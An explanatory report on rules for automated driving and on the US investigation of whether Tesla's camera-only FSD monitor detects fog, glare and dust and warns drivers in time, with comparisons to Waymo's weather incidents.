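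The global rules for automated driving that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 go further, because they include cars with no person to take over. The rules come in two parallel texts, and both distinguish features that need a person as a fallback from features that do not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company Autocrypt. If there is such a person, the system must verify that they are ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or the person fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with that term in part of a table.

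In early December 2026, neither text was binding on carmakers everywhere. UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries can approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals, was still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries are expected to begin incorporating it but can decline if they give reasons. In March, Sidley noted that the United States had no federal regulation of this kind for automated driving.

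Interpretation of the new rules is also still developing. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a guidance document covering normal, critical and failure situations went to the forum's session of 16 to 20 November. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets separate EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

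The US rule on emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, is far more specific about darkness. Its night tests take place with at most 0.2 lux of light from the surroundings, about as much as a full moon gives. Testers run them with dipped and with full-beam headlights. The car must warn the driver and avoid touching an adult dummy in three situations:

| Adult dummy in the dark | Test speeds |
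|---|---|
| Crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Standing in the car's path, facing away | 10–55 km/h |
| Walking ahead in the same direction at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h |

Under the earlier assumptions, a car at 60 km/h has to detect the crossing dummy at least 28 metres away. The child dummy appears only in daylight tests. The standard also excludes tests in rain, on wet roads and in fog that affects visibility, so a car can pass even if its emergency braking fails completely in fog.

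The standard requires the system to check continuously for malfunctions, including a loss of performance caused only by an obstructed sensor, and to switch on a warning light when it detects one. The light must also come on if the system lowers its own performance below the required level. Mud on a camera clearly falls under this requirement. Fog between a clean camera and a pedestrian is a harder case, because it doesn't obstruct the sensor and doesn't necessarily make the system change its settings. On a plain reading, an emergency braking system that misses people in fog without detecting a problem might not have to give a warning.

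Carmakers do not have to comply with the US automatic emergency braking rule yet. The deadline for large manufacturers is 1 September 2029, and on 24 November 2026 NHTSA, the US road safety agency, proposed moving it to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposed delay to preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal, which is open to public comment, would also add procedures for checking that the system detects a malfunction and alerts the driver.

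The industry has opposed the standard from the start. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that a carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since that February. The agency had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls delaying the rule unnecessary and dangerous to road users (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Both sides can cite poor test results in low light, the industry as a reason to give engineers more time and safety advocates as the reason for having a requirement.

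ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from equipment that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Manufacturers who follow it identify conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour, such as fog that hides a pedestrian, and reduce the risk until it is acceptable. They can improve the sensors, restrict the conditions in which the system operates or hand control to a driver. The standard sets no minimum visibility or maximum miss rate, and it binds a manufacturer only where a law or contract refers to it.

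### What driverless taxis do in fog and at night

Waymo says its cars drive in fog without a person at the wheel, for example in San Francisco. Heated sensors with automatic cleaning let a car continue without having to pull over. When the system detects reduced tyre grip, it adjusts speed, acceleration and braking. Waymo's account does not cover whether the cars also slow down when fog shortens detection distance. Waymo says it has clear guidelines on when its cars operate in local conditions, but the account includes no visibility limit.

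InsideEVs' *Five Waymo Robotaxis Blocked SF Traffic Because Of Heavy Fog* describes how five Waymo cars stopped in fog and blocked a residential street in San Francisco early one morning in 2023. Four stopped in the first lane and the fifth straddled the centre line. In one sense the cars responded as intended, since they could not handle the conditions. But they stopped only after entering the fog, and in a place where other vehicles had to get past them.

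Fog also tends to affect many cars at once, unlike a broken sensor. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 did the same. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and request remote help in uncertain situations. During the power cut, so many Waymo cars needed help that the company could not deal with them all. Koopman called this an "operational management failure" and argued that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble began. The same argument applies to dense fog. A fleet operator can see that several cars in one district have raised alarms and keep the others away, which no single car can do.

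Waymo has used this option for other weather. It paused its entire San Francisco service during a flash flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports, and halted service in five cities over flood risk in May 2026. A recall that month matters for monitor design because the cars could detect a hazard and still fail to respond properly. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, 3,791 vehicles had software that could let them keep driving after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable.

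Tesla has limited its camera-only service at night, as described earlier. The public accounts of the fog and flood incidents omit the distance driven in such weather, so nobody can work out how often a driverless car stops in fog or fails to stop when it should.

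## The US investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises. Because FSD relies only on cameras, Tesla gave it a monitor called degradation detection. The monitor should detect when glare, fog or dust has spoiled the camera images and alert the driver in time. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether it does this. The monitor's public record is more detailed than that of any other visibility monitor in mass use, although most of Tesla's own evidence is confidential.

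### The monitor and its alerts

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarises the first phase of the investigation, Tesla developed degradation detection when it began dropping radar in mid-2021 and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

Tesla has not publicly explained how the monitor works. The best clues come from NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. In it, NHTSA asks about a "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and an apparently newer "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For both, it asks for the size of the training data and the threshold that triggers a response, so they are probably trained classifiers, like the weather classifiers described earlier. It is unclear whether they use the camera image itself or internal signals from FSD's neural networks.

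The agency distinguishes between visual alerts, visual alerts with sound, and alerts that never reach the driver. An alert that the car only records can't help the driver prevent a crash, though engineers can use it to study one afterward.

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Drivers now have to look at the display to notice the alert, but a driver who is supervising properly looks mostly at the road. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change. If many of the alerts were unnecessary, drivers could have learned to ignore them even when they were red and had a chime. NHTSA has asked for the studies and tests behind the decision, but Tesla's explanation is not public.

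### From one death to 3.2 million cars

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (Krisher, 2024) identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y and the place as Rimrock, Arizona. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day.

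NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened the investigation with this crash and three others. All four happened after a car entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. NHTSA does not specify which condition was present in the crash that killed the pedestrian.

In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which it opened with another NHTSA summary (2026) of the same title. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The two phases differ in more than size:

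| | Preliminary evaluation PE24031 | Engineering analysis EA26002 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
| Cars (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes at opening | 4 | 9 |
| Alleged defect | Failure to fully detect poor visibility or respond to it appropriately | Failure to detect degraded performance and warn the driver appropriately |
| A crash counts if FSD was engaged within | 30 seconds before it | 15 seconds before it |

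The nine crashes caused one death and one injury. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) contains the wording of the first alleged defect. Under that wording, a car that recognised fog and warned the driver but did not slow down could still have been defective. The 2026 wording focuses on the monitor and its alert, although NHTSA still asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers before FSD turns itself off.

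### Late and missing alerts

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar surroundings, where the monitor either did not detect the problem or did not give the driver enough time to react. In each of these further crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

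NHTSA does not publish the number of seconds between alert and impact. At 100 km/h, an attentive driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 97 metres to stop, as calculated earlier. A car travelling at that speed covers this distance in 3.5 seconds, so braking alone cannot prevent a collision if the alert comes less than 3.5 seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle. At 50 km/h, the minimum is about 2.5 seconds. A driver who has stopped paying attention needs longer, as the research on handovers shows.

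A persistence monitor might have flagged the vehicles that FSD detected and then lost, but not those it never detected.

### How much the update might have helped

Tesla analysed the crashes and told NHTSA that the updated monitor may have affected three of the nine had it been in the cars at the time. It might not have prevented those three, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds. The analysis implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. The public summaries do not explain why, but the new version might still fail to recognise those conditions or recognise them too late.

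Three out of nine is a very rough measure of the update's value. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, which they are not, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Tesla was already developing the update when the investigation began. If its engineers used any of these crashes to design the update, it would probably do worse on new ones.

NHTSA is concerned about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". But in March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so it was hard to judge from later crashes whether the new version worked better.

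### Crashes that may be missing

Tesla told NHTSA that it could not consistently identify and analyse crashes because of limits in its data and labelling. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined, so the count of nine could be too low.

A faulty monitor can make this problem worse. If a carmaker searches its records for crashes with a visibility alert, it will miss those in which the monitor gave no alert, which are the most important for judging the monitor. It is not known whether Tesla searched this way. NHTSA's 2024 definition of relevant crashes mentioned poor visibility that the car had detected or a consumer had alleged. The 2026 definition adds poor visibility identified in an assessment after the crash.

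In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had received numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes, and was auditing whether the company complied with the reporting rules. This separate audit covers Tesla's crash reports in general, not only those involving poor visibility.

### What an assessor needs to know

The July 2026 letter is useful beyond this case because it lists the evidence that an outsider would need to judge a visibility monitor:

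| What NHTSA requested | What an assessor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed conditions and correct non-alarms | How often the monitor is wrong in each direction |
| Alarm thresholds and any changes to them | Whether Tesla made the monitor more or less sensitive |
| Time from an obscurity coming into view to its recognition, the alert and FSD switching off | Whether a driver has time to act |
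| Numbers of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data, with ten random examples of each condition that triggers the monitor | Whether Tesla prepared the monitor for these conditions |
| Greatest distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How fast the car can safely drive in each |
| Changes since April 2023 to reduce false braking, and their side effects | Whether fewer false alarms led to more misses |

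A request is not a finding. NHTSA's question about thresholds, for example, is no evidence that Tesla set them badly.

The four alarm counts would be the most valuable item, but an assessor would also need to know how common poor visibility is in the test data. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of degraded scenes and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If half the test scenes are degraded, 98% of its alarms in testing are correct, but that share falls to 31% on the road if only one scene in 100 there is degraded.

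Separate times for each step would show which steps delay a warning. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h is 150 metres from a stopped vehicle when glare starts to degrade the image. The monitor recognises the glare after 1 second, the alert appears 0.5 seconds later, and the driver brakes 1.5 seconds after that. The car stops about 12 metres short of the vehicle. If the monitor takes one second longer, the car hits the vehicle at about 54 km/h.

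The detection distances matter even if the alert works perfectly. NHTSA wants them together with the visibility or fog density at which Tesla measured them. An assessor could then calculate a safe speed for each condition and check whether FSD keeps to it, instead of relying on the driver to respond to the alert.

NHTSA also asks Tesla to define "regressions", a performance measure that appears often in the company's internal documents. In software engineering, a regression usually means that a new version does something worse than an old one. If Tesla uses the word in this sense, its records could show whether any update weakened the monitor, a risk that Terrosi and colleagues demonstrated in simulation.

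### The "Radar Saves Us" document

During the first phase, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has asked for the related emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments.

The document is not public. Electrek infers from the title that it almost certainly contains a Tesla analysis showing that radar detects hazards that cameras miss. That is plausible, but a title is weak evidence. The document could also record one team's argument, which other engineers then answered, or describe results from older cameras and software.

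If it does show an advantage for radar, it will matter whether the objects detected were vehicles or pedestrians. Radar might have helped in the crashes where FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead, but evidence about vehicles would not show how many more pedestrians a car with radar would detect.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's explanation that Tesla turned radar off because vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. In private messages that Electrek published, Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed, which Electrek disputes.

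### Tesla's defence

Tesla's main public argument is that FSD does not replace the driver. Krisher reports that the company has repeatedly said the system cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. On this view, a driver who chose to use FSD in fog had a duty to watch the road whether or not an alert appeared.

NHTSA is concerned that drivers may not understand this duty. In 2024, it suggested that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for deciding where and in what conditions to use FSD. In 2025, it told Tesla that some of the company's messaging implied that the system could operate safely without continuous supervision. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate and whether it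 exaggerates the system's abilities. Drivers who believe such statements may watch the road less closely and so depend more on the alert.

Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Krisher that NHTSA's earlier investigation of Tesla's Autopilot had placed responsibility on the driver rather than the car. Brooks sees the FSD investigation as a change because it examines whether the system can detect hazards at all.

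According to NHTSA, Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests the software works on the sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed picture. This could recover brightness differences that ordinary image processing discards, but not information that the sensor never recorded because of fog or extreme glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide the test results and identify the car and software versions that have the feature.

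Tesla may have a stronger case than the public record shows. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first reply confidential permanently, including its assessment of a crash or similar incident and its analysis of how effective FSD is. Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to improve their cars and that hostile parties could use it to smear the brand. Confidentiality protects Tesla's designs, but it prevents independent researchers from checking the claim about three of the nine crashes.

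### The replies due in August and September 2026

Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests. Those eight requests cover "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, regressions, the details of each crash, Tesla's tests, its software changes, the driver alerts and the reduction of false braking. The answers on alarm counts, warning times and the yellow alert were still due in August.

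As of early December 2026, neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published these answers, and there is no sign of a later finding or a recall. The investigation has therefore neither established that the monitor is legally defective nor cleared it.

A recall might require only an online update, not a workshop visit. Krisher notes that Tesla had already recalled FSD twice under pressure from NHTSA, for running stop signs at low speed and for breaking other traffic laws, and that Tesla planned to fix both problems with online updates. An update could make the visibility monitor more sensitive or restore the chime, but it could not add radar to a car built without it.

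### Pedestrians, darkness and driverless cars

Only one of the nine crashes is publicly known to have killed or injured a pedestrian. NHTSA does not separate crashes in fog from those in glare or dust. Glare and fog affect an image differently, so a monitor could detect one and miss the other. The published findings therefore do not show how well Tesla's monitor performs in fog alone.

The investigation largely excludes ordinary darkness. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear rain. A pedestrian in dark clothes beyond the reach of dipped headlights is a borderline case, because the headlights have not cleared the darkness around her. The definition does not obviously cover failures involving pedestrians in reflective clothing, like those in ADAC's night test.

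The crashes also do not show how often the monitor fails, because NHTSA started from collisions and did not count drives on which the monitor warned the driver in time. In its July letter, NHTSA requests monthly mileage for each driving mode, but not for each kind of weather. Nine crashes would mean one every 111,000 miles if Teslas had driven 1 million miles with FSD in poor visibility, but one every 11 million miles if they had driven 100 million. Both mileages are hypothetical, and without a real estimate nobody can compare FSD with a human driver in fog.

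All nine crashes involved a supervised system, but a driverless car has no driver to alert. NHTSA referred to the visibility investigation when it questioned Tesla in May 2025 about its planned robotaxis. Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025) reports that the agency asked how the robotaxis would stay safe in glare, fog, dust, rain and snow. After further questions in July, Tesla replied in meetings, and no public version of its reply is available, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

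On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of its Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. They have no conventional steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), so nobody inside can brake if the car's monitor detects fog as late as FSD did in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.
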